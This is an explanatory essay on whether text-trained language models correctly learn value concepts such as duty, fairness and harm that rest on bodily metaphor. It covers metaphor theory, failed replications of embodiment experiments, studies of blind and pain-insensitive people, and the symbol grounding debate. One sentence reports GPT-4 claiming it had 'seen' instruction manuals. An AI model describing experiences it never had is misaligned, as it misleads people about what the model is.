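# Do language models correctly learn value concepts that rest on bodily metaphor?

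## What does it mean for a value concept to rest on bodily experience?

In English and many other languages, people talk about values using words that also describe bodies and the space around them. Old friends are close, a duty weighs on someone, a fair settlement strikes a balance, and an honest official is upright. Cognitive linguists call this kind of pattern a conceptual metaphor, and many of them argue that people also think about values this way. Language models use the same words fluently, but they learned them largely from writing and have never stood up, carried a load or sat next to a friend. Whether they have learned the concepts correctly depends on what those concepts take from the body and on what counts as learning them.

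### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions become very good. Nothing in this process connects the word "heavy" to the feel of a suitcase. But text contains a lot of information about heavy things, such as how people struggle with them, set them down, and ask for help with them, and a network has to learn much of this to predict well.

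Developers then tune the model on human feedback. They collect people's judgments of its answers, often by asking which of two is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. This matters for value words because the raters have bodies and moral opinions, and their preferences push the model toward some verdicts and away from others. But the model receives only a signal that one piece of text is better than another.

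Most leading models are now multimodal, meaning they train on images as well as text. Researchers therefore use text-only models mainly for comparison, to find out what models can learn from text alone and then what pictures or movement add.

### Metaphor as a way of thinking

In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argued that people understand most abstract concepts through more concrete ones, rejecting the older view of metaphor as poetic ornament. On their account, some concepts come directly from experience and need no metaphor, such as up and down, near and far, containers, eating, and moving things from place to place. People use metaphor to understand others, such as time, ideas and the mind. For example, English speakers talk about spending, wasting and budgeting time, as they do money.

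The theory's vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example that *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) works out in full. People say that a couple has reached a crossroads, or that a relationship isn't going anywhere. Journeys are the source domain, which supplies the terms, and love is the target domain, the one under discussion. The mapping is the set of correspondences between the two domains. The lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, their common goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. A metaphorical entailment is a conclusion about the source domain that carries over to the target domain through these correspondences. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can get it moving again, stay in it and give up on arriving, or leave it. A partner who says "we're stuck" faces the same choices about the relationship.

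Lakoff argues that this is more than a stock of phrases because people carry over the inferences along with the words, and because they easily understand phrases they have never met. One song lyric puts two lovers in the fast lane on the freeway of love. "Freeway" has no settled meaning in talk about love, yet listeners grasp at once that things are moving quickly and that someone may get hurt. A new phrase like this tests understanding better than an old idiom, which a listener or a model can have memorized.

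The mappings are partial. Lakoff and Johnson found that speakers describe ideas as people, plants, food, money and cutting tools, among other things. These metaphors are not all consistent with one another, since money, as they point out, does not grow as plants do. They write that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights", and that people need several to understand one abstract concept.

Using a metaphor competently includes knowing which parts of the source domain do not carry over to the target domain. If I give you a book, you have it and I don't. If I give you information, we both have it, and if I give you a kick, neither of us has it afterwards. Lakoff attributes this to target domain overrides, in which what people already know about the target domain blocks the parts of the mapping that would contradict it. People know that actions do not persist once they are over, so they don't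 infer that you still have the kick.

### What the body contributes

Many source domains rest on image schemas, which are simple, recurring patterns of bodily experience such as up and down, balance, path or container. Evans and Green (2006), in *Embodiment and conceptual structure*, trace the up-down schema to anatomy and gravity. People have a head at one end and feet at the other, and unsupported things fall, so people look down for fallen objects and stoop to pick them up. The container schema has an inside, an outside and a boundary, and it leads people to expect, for example, that coffee will pour out of an overturned cup. Their list also includes near and far, several patterns of force, and four kinds of balance, including twin-pan balance and equilibrium.

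Image schemas draw on more than one sense. Evans and Green note that blind people also have the container and path schemas, because hearing, touch, movement and the sense of balance contribute to them too. Lacking one sense evidently doesn't prevent a person from having these schemas, but a text-only model has no senses at all.

Evans and Green describe image schemas as summaries of perceptual states, closer to the memory of a physical experience than to a description of one. They compare these schemas to the feel of driving, which people can't learn from a manual. If that is right, a text-only model cannot have image schemas in the form that people have them. It might still have something with the same structure, which is enough for many inferences. For example, a system can infer that whatever is in a cup in a cupboard is also in the cupboard, without ever having reached into a cupboard.

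The pairing of weight with duty, or nearness with affection, still needs explaining. Grady (1997), in *Foundations of Meaning*, attributes such pairings to correlation in experience. Lifting something heavy brings strain and discomfort, so weight comes to stand for hardship. People are often physically near those they are intimate with, so nearness comes to stand for intimacy. Grady rejects an older explanation, going back to Aristotle, that the paired things resemble each other. Happiness and brightness, for instance, have no obvious feature in common, yet people speak of a sunny disposition. As evidence for correlation, Grady lists words for weight or carrying that also mean hardship, suffering or gravity in eight languages, including Medieval Irish, Ancient Greek, Japanese, Swahili and Arabic. English "light", by contrast, never means "difficult". Grady concedes that the evidence is suggestive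 rather than exhaustive, but coincidence is a poor explanation for the same pattern in eight such distant languages.

### From standing upright to the fall from grace

Bodily metaphors can shape how a person reasons about morality. *Metaphor, Morality, and Politics* (Lakoff, 1995) counts roughly two dozen metaphors for morality and gives special attention to one that begins with posture, in which being good is being upright.

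| Source domain: standing and falling | Target domain: right and wrong | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Being upright | Being good | an upstanding citizen |
| Being low | Being bad | a low thing to do |
| Falling | Doing evil | the fall from grace |
| A force that can topple someone | Temptation, or an evil from outside | standing up to evil |
| The strength to stay standing | Moral strength | having the backbone to resist |

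Each entailment in the table builds on the ones above it. Standing is better than falling, and a person who stands can fall. Something has to cause the fall, so evil becomes a force, either outside the person (an enemy, a hardship) or inside (greed, anger, lust). Staying upright against a force takes strength. People build physical strength through discipline and self-denial, so they must build moral strength in the same way, and punishment can then be good for them. Someone who lacks moral strength will eventually give way, so Lakoff's last entailment is that moral weakness is itself a form of immorality, "immorality waiting to happen".

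That last step is questionable. In the source domain, a person with weak legs is likely to fall, but while they are standing they are as upright as anyone. The mapping alone therefore supports only the conclusion that a morally weak person is at risk of doing wrong. Concluding that they are guilty requires a further belief, perhaps that everyone could have trained harder. Other possible conclusions are so plainly wrong that nobody draws them, such as that a patient is less honest while flat on their back in a hospital bed.

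People also differ in how much weight they give the metaphor. On Lakoff's analysis, American conservatives rank moral strength first, while liberals use the same metaphor but give it less weight than empathy and care. His essay is openly partisan. It supports its claims about the metaphors with turns of phrase and policy positions, and reports no experiments of its own. It gives a good account of how people could reason with these metaphors, but it doesn't show how often they do.

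### The literal base

Lakoff argues that moral metaphors rest on a non-metaphorical base he calls experiential morality, which means promoting other people's well-being and not harming them. In his view, people experience well-being without metaphor. Other things being equal, they are better off healthy than sick, strong than weak, free than imprisoned, cared for than neglected, clean than filthy, and able to stand up without falling over. Depriving someone of these goods harms them. Moral metaphors draw on the same goods, so people speak of moral purity because they prefer being clean, and of uprightness because they prefer standing to falling. Since people nearly everywhere want these things, Lakoff expects similar moral metaphors across cultures.

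We can also use the base to criticise the metaphors. A parent who puts moral strength above everything else can hurt a child in the name of morality, and Lakoff counts this as a moral system contradicting its own foundation. This test is useful even to people who don't share his politics. When a metaphor entails that someone should be hurt, the literal facts about the hurt are a reason to reconsider that entailment.

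Harm therefore differs from the other value concepts at issue in being largely literal. A broken arm or a fever is harm in the plain sense, with no second domain involved. Metaphor extends the word to things that have no body to injure. Grady lists "harm is physical injury" among the basic metaphors, with the examples of rain that hurts someone's chances and a bank that takes a beating. Literal harm is not always purely bodily, though. Lakoff's list includes being rich rather than poor, and poverty is a social condition as well as a felt one.

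Closeness, burden and balance have no such literal core as value concepts. Their plain senses concern distance, weight and equilibrium, so they are metaphorical from the start when they refer to intimacy, duty and fairness. Balance has the least settled source of the three. In the 1995 essay, Lakoff treats handing out objects as the source domain for fairness, whether in equal shares, by impartial rule or according to rights. Balance appears only in moral accounting, where people repay good and bad deeds like debts until the books are even. The source matters because a body keeping its footing, a pair of scales and a ledger support different conclusions; for example, a ledger can stay out of balance for years without anything collapsing.

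The difference helps in diagnosing a model's mistakes. A model that misjudges harm may lack facts about what hurts people. But a model may know every relevant fact about loads and duties and still misjudge burdens, because it assumes duties are too much like loads or not enough like them.

### Origin or daily use?

Even in people, the claim that a concept "rests on" bodily experience can describe where the concept came from or how it works now. Jamrozik, McQuire and colleagues (2015), in *Metaphor*, distinguish two views. On the strong view, understanding "he's feeling down" engages the brain systems that process space every time, however familiar the phrase. On the weaker view, which they favour, new metaphors draw on sensorimotor knowledge (knowledge from the senses and from movement), but repeated use removes most of it. For example, someone who hears that negotiation is a muscle, and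 later hears the same of reading and concentration, ends up with a new sense of "muscle" that no longer involves the body, roughly "something that improves with practice".

If the strong view holds, a text-only model lacks part of what human understanding consists of, no matter what it writes. If the weaker view holds, adults mostly work with the stripped-down sense too, and that sense is a pattern of relations that text could convey.

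Jamrozik and colleagues also consider the objection that a person cannot map knowledge onto a concept they do not yet have. They answer that the target concept may begin as a sparse placeholder, which metaphors then fill in. The objection still counts against the idea that our concept of duty is only our concept of weight applied to a new subject. That idea is also inconsistent with Lakoff's overrides, since a person who knows which conclusions about loads not to apply to duties must know something about duties that did not come from loads. Some of that knowledge comes from living with other people, and some, presumably, from being told.

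### Four standards of correctness

In *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, a philosophy thesis on language in AI, Alberts (2020) distinguished replicating human language use from merely mimicking it. Alberts cited the often nonsensical scripts that AI programs wrote at the time as a sign of what statistical methods lacked. Today's models write coherent scripts, so that evidence no longer holds. The distinction is also too coarse for value concepts, because "learning correctly" can mean at least four things. The example of duty as a burden shows how they differ.

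The least demanding standard is familiarity with the expressions. A model meets it if it can explain "get off my back", complete "she shouldered the", and interpret "a heavy responsibility" without taking "heavy" to mean physical weight. Such phrases are common in text, so a model that predicts text would almost certainly learn them.

A second standard is a human-like internal structure. To apply it, researchers examine the model's internal states, rather than its answers, to see whether they relate duty, weight, strain and relief to one another roughly as people do. The match need not be exact, since two people do not match exactly either, but there is no agreement on how close it must be.

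Third, a model that has learned the concept draws the right inferences from the metaphor and avoids the wrong ones. People who share a load each carry less, and the same is often true of people who share a duty. But when two witnesses swear to tell the truth, each has the full duty. A person can also get rid of a load by putting it down, but a father who walks out on his children still has a duty to them. A model will get these cases wrong if it treats every duty as a load, or if it never uses the comparison.

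Giving sound verdicts in new cases is hardest of all. Suppose one sister lives near an ailing parent and visits every day, while the other lives abroad and pays for a nurse. Is the burden fairly divided? The burden metaphor frames the question, but a sound verdict also needs facts about time, money and exhaustion, and a view of what the sisters owe. Agreement with most people is useful evidence that a verdict is sound, but it doesn't guarantee it, because most people can be wrong and communities differ. Practical Ethics' *Metaphors We Moralize By* summarises Edward Slingerland's observation that modern Western talk often treats rights as possessions, whereas Chinese moral talk more often uses bounded space, with lines that a person may overstep. A model that faithfully follows either tradition could look mistaken to someone raised in the other.

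A model can meet one of the four standards and fail another. It may explain every idiom about burdens and still conclude that two witnesses each owe half the truth. It may group its concepts much as people do but change its verdict on the sisters when someone replaces the word "burden" with "task". Conversely, a system whose inner workings are unlike any person's might give verdicts that thoughtful people would accept after hearing its reasons. Each study of language models discussed below bears on one or two of the standards, and success on those doesn't show that a model meets the others.

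## Do people's own moral concepts depend on their bodies?

People's understanding of duty or harm is the obvious standard for judging a language model's, but researchers disagree about how much people's understanding depends on their bodies. Some psychologists have changed what people physically felt, or reminded them of good and bad deeds, and looked for the effects they would expect if moral concepts rest on bodily metaphor. Others have studied people who have lacked a kind of experience, such as sight or pain, since birth.

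### Three claims of dependence

A moral concept could depend on the body through its history, through how each person learns it, or through how people use it now. For duty and weight, the historical claim is that people came to think of duties as burdens because they had carried loads. The learning claim is that each person needs some experience of loads to acquire the concept. The use claim, the strong view that Jamrozik and colleagues describe, is that whenever someone judges a duty too heavy, they draw on the brain systems they use to feel and lift weights.

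The historical claim can be true while the other two are false. English speakers took "flash in the pan" from flintlock muskets, whose priming powder sometimes flared without firing the shot. People who have never seen a musket still use the phrase correctly. The learning claim can be true without the use claim if people need the experience to learn a concept but not to use it later. But the strictest form of the use claim implies the learning claim, since nobody can re-enact a sensation they have never had.

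The use claim also has weaker forms. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: re-enacting a sensation may be necessary for understanding, may help without being necessary, or may play no role.

For a text-only model the historical claim is harmless, because people with bodies wrote the text. The learning claim would be a serious obstacle.

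### Guilt and soap

The best-known experiments on the use claim concern washing. In 2006 Zhong and Liljenquist reported that reminders of wrongdoing make people want to get clean, which psychologists call the Macbeth effect. In one experiment, 27 people copied a story by hand for what was supposedly a handwriting study. The narrator finds a document that a rival for promotion badly needs, and either shreds it or leaves it on the rival's desk, depending on the version. Participants then rated ten products from 1 to 7. Those who copied the shredding story gave soap, toothpaste and other cleaning products an average of 4.95, compared with 3.75 in the other group. The two groups rated the remaining products about the same.

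Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Here d was about 1, which is very large for such a subtle intervention. Other experiments seemed consistent with this result. People who recalled their own misdeed tended to choose an antiseptic wipe over a pen as a gift. In later work by Lee and Schwarz, people who had typed a lie preferred hand sanitizer, and people who had spoken one preferred mouthwash.

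Earp, Everett and colleagues, in *Out, damned spot*, had taken the finding for granted in earlier work and set out to extend it. When their pilot study failed to show it, they obtained the original materials and repeated the copying experiment with 153 students in Britain, then ran online versions with 156 Americans and 286 Indians. They chose India because moral talk there strongly emphasizes purity. None of the three studies found the effect. The British students' average desire for cleaning products was 3.08 after the shredding story and 3.09 after the kind one, and the Indian participants wanted the products slightly less after reading about the misdeed.

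*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments with samples from 36 countries and territories. Its much larger version of the copying experiment had 7,001 participants, and both groups rated cleaning products 3.95 on average. With that many participants, even an effect one-twentieth the size of the original would probably have shown up.

Siev, Zuckerman and Siev (2018), in *The Relationship Between Immorality And Cleansing*, pooled 15 studies of the effect. The average effect size was g = 0.17 (g is close to d, with a correction for small samples). Among studies from independent laboratories, the average was 0.07, not significantly different from zero. They concluded that there is little evidence for an overall effect, though one might exist under certain conditions.

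The case against the copying experiment is therefore very strong. Researchers have tested the wipe and hand-washing experiments less thoroughly. Earp and colleagues cite two groups who failed to reproduce them, but one changed the procedure and the other used small samples. Earp and colleagues also stress that their own results don't rule out every link between moral and physical purity. Some cultures plainly treat certain people and acts as defiling, whether or not the copying experiment can be reproduced.

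### Heavy clipboards, bitter drinks and dark rooms

Experiments on physical weight are directly relevant to the idea of duty as a burden. In earlier experiments, people holding a heavy clipboard thought it more important that a decision be made fairly, and people wearing a heavy backpack reported more guilt and were less willing to cheat. *No Effect of Weight on Judgments of Importance in the Moral Domain* (Rabelo, Keller and colleagues, 2015) tested the clipboard effect on a Brazilian campus and did not find it. Portuguese speakers also call a serious matter heavy, so the metaphor was available to the participants.

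In the first experiment, 56 passers-by read about a student asking to borrow a classmate's notes. Their clipboards weighed either about 300 grams or about 1.5 kilograms, and the weight made no significant difference to how important they thought it was to help. In the second, 96 people rated the wrongness of five acts, including keeping a lost wallet and eating a dead pet dog, on a ten-point scale. The average was 7.12 with a light clipboard and 7.18 with a heavy one. A third experiment, with 100 people, did not reproduce two earlier findings, one on the rating of a job applicant and the other on funding for public causes.

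Rabelo and colleagues examined 25 published experiments on weight and importance, most with fewer than 100 participants. Results from samples that small should vary a lot by chance, even if the effect is real. These results were so similar that chance would produce such uniformity less than once in 100,000 times. Probably, experiments that found no effect went unpublished, or researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that showed an effect. After a statistical correction for this selective reporting, no positive effect remained.

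Those 25 experiments include five with backpacks, so the doubt extends to the guilt finding. But the Brazilian experiments used only clipboards. The backpack researchers had argued that a load on the back is associated with guilt and a load in the arms with importance. If they are right, experiments with clipboards are not a suitable test of the guilt finding.

Taste gave a similar result. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported in 2011 that, among 57 participants, those who drank something bitter judged misdeeds more harshly than those who drank something sweet or neutral. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports a replication with 1,137 people across 11 studies. The pooled effects were smaller than the original and statistically indistinguishable from zero, both overall and among political conservatives, who had shown the clearest effect in 2011. In one analysis,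 the bitter drink produced harsher judgments than the neutral drink, but not harsher than the sweet one. If disgust were responsible, the bitter drink should have produced harsher judgments than both.

The evidence on brightness is more mixed. Banerjee, Chatterjee and Sinha had found, in samples of 40 and 74, that people who recalled their own unethical deeds saw the room as darker than people who recalled good ones. Brandt, IJzerman and Blanken, in *Does Recalling Moral Behavior Change the Perception of Brightness?*, ran four larger replications, two online and two in a Dutch laboratory, and did not find the effect. When they pooled all the available studies, the average was d = 0.14, just short of statistical significance. But a second, independent laboratory had found the effect using the same online recruitment service, and they could not explain why the results differed. They declined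 to call the original finding either false or confirmed. The measure may be part of the problem, since people sitting in identical cubicles under the same 66-watt lamp gave estimates of its power that typically differed from the average by more than 150 watts.

These failures don't all count against the same theory. Lakoff and Johnson's account predicts that the body influences moral judgment, which is what the clipboard and bitter drink studies test. The studies of whether a bad deed makes soap more attractive or a room seem darker test the reverse effect, which their account does not predict.

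### What defenders can still say

Klein and colleagues found that results varied more with the effect under study than with where or on whom they tested it. This counts against the reply that such effects are delicate and depend on the culture, the laboratory or the exact wording, although that could be true in any single case. Their procedures could also detect effects on moral judgment. For example, they replicated the finding that people hold a grown man more responsible for an accident than a baby, with an effect (d = 0.95) slightly larger than in the original study.

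A better reply is that the experiments are narrow. A person could draw on their sense of weight whenever they think about a heavy responsibility, and the clipboard in their hands might still make no difference. Brain imaging bears on this more directly, but *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* (Minervino, Martín and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies with conflicting results. In one, texture metaphors such as "a rough day" activated a touch-processing brain region more than literal sentences with the same meaning did. In another, the sentence "the public grasped the idea" did not engage the primary motor areas. Activation may also be a by-product of understanding a metaphor, so these studies can't establish that people need it to understand one.

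Other defenders, like Jamrozik and colleagues, give up the use claim for familiar phrases and keep it for new ones. The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner explain the difference with a theory they call the career of metaphor. They hold that people compare the two domains only while a metaphor is new, and later retrieve the abstract sense that the word has acquired. "Weighty" can now mean "important", and nobody has to think of scales to understand it. This would explain why the weight of a clipboard has no effect on moral judgment. It would also mean that adults can talk about burdens without thinking of physical loads, much as people say "a flash in the pan" without thinking of muskets.

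If the body still matters for new metaphors, teaching people a new metaphor should produce a bodily effect. To test this, Slepian and Ambady (2014), in *Simulating sensorimotor metaphors*, had 200 students read a short passage attributed to a philosopher. One version ended by describing the past as something heavy that people carry with them, and the other by saying that past decisions carry no weight and that the present must be held with care. The students then estimated the weight of the same 1.5-kilogram hardback, but half saw it with its faded 1984 cover and half with a fresh 2011 dust jacket.

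Students who had read that the past is heavy estimated the old-looking book's weight at 57.5 ounces on average, while those who had read that the present is heavy estimated 39.8. The pattern reversed for the new-looking book, with average estimates of 38.9 and 50.9 ounces respectively. The metaphor had no such effect on students who saw only a photograph of the book, or on estimates of how popular it was among scientists. Slepian and Ambady conclude that reading the passage had linked the idea of the past to the sensation of weight, since a merely verbal association should have affected guesses about the photograph too.

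The design is clever, but each comparison involved only about 50 people and passed the usual threshold for significance by a modest margin. The experiments on washing and weight looked similar before attempts to repeat them failed, so this one needs a large replication before it can support much. If the result holds up, it supports the use claim. It also weakens part of the learning claim, because the students had no history of feeling heavier when they thought about the past. They learned the connection from a couple of sentences, and only the feeling of weight came from their bodies.

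### What people born blind know about colour

Experiments with clipboards and drinks can't test the learning claim, because every participant has a lifetime of bodily experience. People born blind offer a better test. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person told that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture.

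Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave cards with the names of 30 animals to 20 people born blind and to a sighted comparison group. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared the two groups' piles using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

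Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This method fails for colour, because a polar bear, a sheep and a swan are all white but otherwise have little in common. Colour is also where the blind group differed most from the sighted group. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people described it far more consistently than shape or texture. Inferring appearance from the kind of animal also misses exceptions. Only the sighted group put the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig in a separate pile when sorting by texture.

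People can infer some of the structure of colour without seeing it. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a later study by Kim's team with 20 blind and 19 sighted people. About half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and thought it less likely that two books would. They reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that the inhabitants used for power. The two groups also gave similar explanations, with about half of each saying that the colour of something like a stop sign is a matter of convention.

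So the blind participants lacked many of the particular facts, but they understood why things have the colours they do. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues found the same kind of reasoning in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, where they asked 19 people born blind how many colours various objects have. The participants estimated that a fairy-tale book has more colours than an instruction manual, and explained that colours catch a child's attention. Their estimates correlated with sighted people's at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people.

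The researchers gave the same task to an older, text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Its estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both groups, so text carries much of this information. Its explanations were less trustworthy. For example, its answer about the number of colours in an instruction manual referred to manuals the model had "seen".

Blind and sighted people seem to understand some visual words in the same way. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues asked 21 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of words were in meaning while their brains were scanned. The two groups' judgments of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" were indistinguishable, although a glow can't be heard or touched. Their judgments about animals differed in part. The brain regions that respond to these kinds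 of words in sighted people also responded in blind people, including regions whose activity other researchers had attributed to visual memory.

People can also learn odd pairings between the senses from language, though apparently in weaker form. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had never experienced colour also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

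### Metaphors without the sense they come from

The study by Minervino and colleagues comes closer to the moral case than research on colour knowledge does, because it tests whether people can use a source domain in metaphor, not just whether they know about it. Spanish speakers, like English speakers, talk about understanding as seeing, and describe books as clear and ideas as luminous. If interpreting such phrases means re-enacting the experience of sight, people born blind should struggle with them. The researchers asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to choose the best meaning for a series of expressions, and the two groups did equally well. They also did equally well in a second experiment, which used expressions so unusual that a Google search returned few or no examples. Nobody can have memorized the meanings of those expressions, so the career of metaphor doesn't explain the result.

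Gentner's structure-mapping theory, an older theory of analogy, holds that a metaphor carries over relations between things instead of sensations. Minervino and colleagues illustrate it with Virginia Woolf's image of a woman who lets her life run to waste like a tap left on. Readers know that water flows from the tap to the drain and is gone, and that letting it run for no purpose wastes it. They also think of life as flowing from the present into the past, where it too is gone. They match the two flows, so that water corresponds to life, the tap to the present and the drain to the past. They favour these matches because they belong to a connected system, in which the flow causes the disappearance on both sides. They then apply the idea of waste to life and infer that the woman is wasting hers by letting it pass without purpose. On this account, readers need to know how taps work but don't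 have to picture one.

Understanding the metaphor may even take less knowledge than using its source word literally. A person probably can't tell whether movement or a dirty lens blurred a photograph without having seen such photographs. But anyone who knows that blurred pictures are imprecise can understand what it means for a report to give a blurred picture of events.

This counts heavily against the strict use claim for visual metaphors, and against the claim that each learner needs the particular sense a metaphor comes from. But it would be an extrapolation to conclude from people who lack one sense that people could manage without any. Someone born blind may understand "a closer look at an idea" through touch. Evans and Green note that touch, movement and balance also contribute to image schemas, so blind people's grasp of burden or uprightness could be fully bodily.

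### Judging pain without having felt it

Pain matters most for the concept of harm, because it is a large part of what that concept is about. A few people are born with congenital insensitivity to pain, so burns and fractures hardly hurt them. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) compared such patients with other people on three tasks.

When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' ratings of the pain did not differ from the comparison group's. The patients were also about as ready to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events with no visible or audible reaction, they gave significantly lower ratings, varied more among themselves and felt less distress. Among the patients, but not in the comparison group, ratings of clips and faces depended strongly on the rater's empathy.

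Later brain scans suggest that the patients process other people's pain in a partly different way from most people. According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, the patients showed activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex, which respond both to a person's own pain and to the sight of other people's. They also used additional frontal regions, perhaps because they were deliberately working out the other person's perspective rather than simply feeling their pain. The Psychologist, reporting on the same 2009 study, adds that the more empathetic patients showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's point of view.

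The learning claim is therefore too strong for pain, since people who have hardly felt it can still know a good deal about when and how much others hurt. Experience of pain does seem to help when the scene shows no expression of it. The study is limited as evidence about morality because it measured ratings of pain, not judgments of wrongdoing, and because the patients, unlike a text-only model, have felt fear, grief and other kinds of suffering.

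A text-only model always works from descriptions, and the patients' ratings matched everyone else's when they did the same. But many descriptions, like the silent video clips, leave out how an injury felt. A report may mention only that a worker trapped a hand in a machine and finished the shift. If missing experience affects a model's judgment of harm as it affected the patients' ratings, the model should underestimate harm most in cases like this one.

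## Can a model trained on text mean anything by its words?

People who lack one sense can still use the others to connect their words to the world. A text-only model has no senses, and some philosophers and linguists conclude that its words mean nothing, however well it uses them. Suppose a hospital gives one nurse the Christmas shift for the fifth year running, and a text-only model calls the rota unfair. The nurse understands the remark, but on this view the model meant nothing by it, because its word "unfair" is connected only to other words. Grounding is the researchers' term for the missing link between a word or internal state and something outside language.

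### Harnad's dictionary

The problem got its name from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). Harnad, a psychologist, was writing about AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. The rules depended only on the symbols' shapes, so a person could follow them without knowing what any symbol stood for. People could read the results as statements about horses or chess, but they supplied that interpretation themselves. Harnad calls such meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads.

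Harnad's main example is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might, with great effort, learn Chinese from it, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts by drawing on a language they know and on what people tend to write about. For a learner with no first language and no experience of the world, each entry would lead only to more characters, whose entries lead to others, which Harnad compares to a merry-go-round. He adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, so the argument seems to apply to language models too.

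*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) restates the example using graph theory. Definitions form loops, as when a dictionary explains "fair" as "just" and "just" as "fair", so nobody can learn every word from definitions alone. But a reader who already knows a suitable core of words, called the grounding kernel, can learn all the others from definitions, so only the core needs a connection to the world.

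Harnad proposed that words get their meaning through the senses. In his account, people form internal copies of what they see and hear, which let them tell one horse from another. They also learn which features distinguish horses from everything else, so they can name a horse when they see one. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, and then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight, because "zebra" is connected to the senses through the other two words.

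Fairness has no shape or colour, so a learner would have to build "fair" from simpler words such as "share", "same" and "turn", as Harnad builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". The learner needs senses to ground the simpler words, but nothing in the argument requires it to know what keeping its balance feels like. Harnad's behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A text-only model fails this test because it can't look at two slices of cake and see which is bigger. But the theory gives little reason to expect the model to judge fairness badly once somebody has described the slices in words.

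### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument specifically about language models. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. For a speaker, that something is a communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. They write meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent people can use it to convey. To understand an utterance is to work out *i* from *e*.

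They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how the second islander will answer the first. Then it cuts the cable and answers in the second islander's place.

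The octopus handles small talk well. Then the first islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which the other islander often used to say. The first islander may accept this, but only because people assume that whoever writes English sentences means something by them. Finally, a bear attacks the islander, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, which the octopus can't give.

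The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning pairs expressions with intents, and these concern things outside language.
2. Training text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things pair up by seeing only one of the sets.

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They predict that such a system will eventually use language differently from a competent speaker, and that a sensitive enough test will detect the difference.

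The examples they chose for that prediction no longer support it. When they described the bear to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult.

The third premise is the weakest, because expressions are not random with respect to the world. People tend to narrate events in the order they happened, and they write down how to tie ropes and what they meant by an earlier remark. The octopus overheard two people chatting, while a language model trains on manuals, court judgments and advice columns. Bender and Koller could answer that all of this is still form. That answer defends the claim that the octopus means nothing by its words, but it gives no reason to think that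 anyone will detect this.

A nurse who calls the rota "unfair" might intend to complain about it or to get it changed. Bender and Koller argue that a learner needs access to such intents to learn what words mean, which in practice means sharing situations with speakers. A body helps, but they don't require bodily sensation, since they allow that intents can concern abstract things such as bank accounts. If they are right, a model should handle disputes about fairness well when they resemble ones people have often written about, and make mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

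### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Others reject the first premise. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argued in 2022 that important parts of meaning come from a concept's role, or its relations to other concepts, and that a language model's internal states can have such relations to each other. Some philosophers similarly hold that a word's meaning is the set of inferences it supports. Part of knowing what "bachelor" means, for instance, is being able to infer that a bachelor is unmarried. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also disagrees with Harnad and suggests that meanings may well be grounded in other symbols.

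Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a learner who knows only how words relate to one another can get from words to other words, but not to the things they stand for. They grant that inferences may be all there is to the meaning of "and", which doesn't stand for anything in the world. But most words do stand for something, so inferences alone don't give their meaning.

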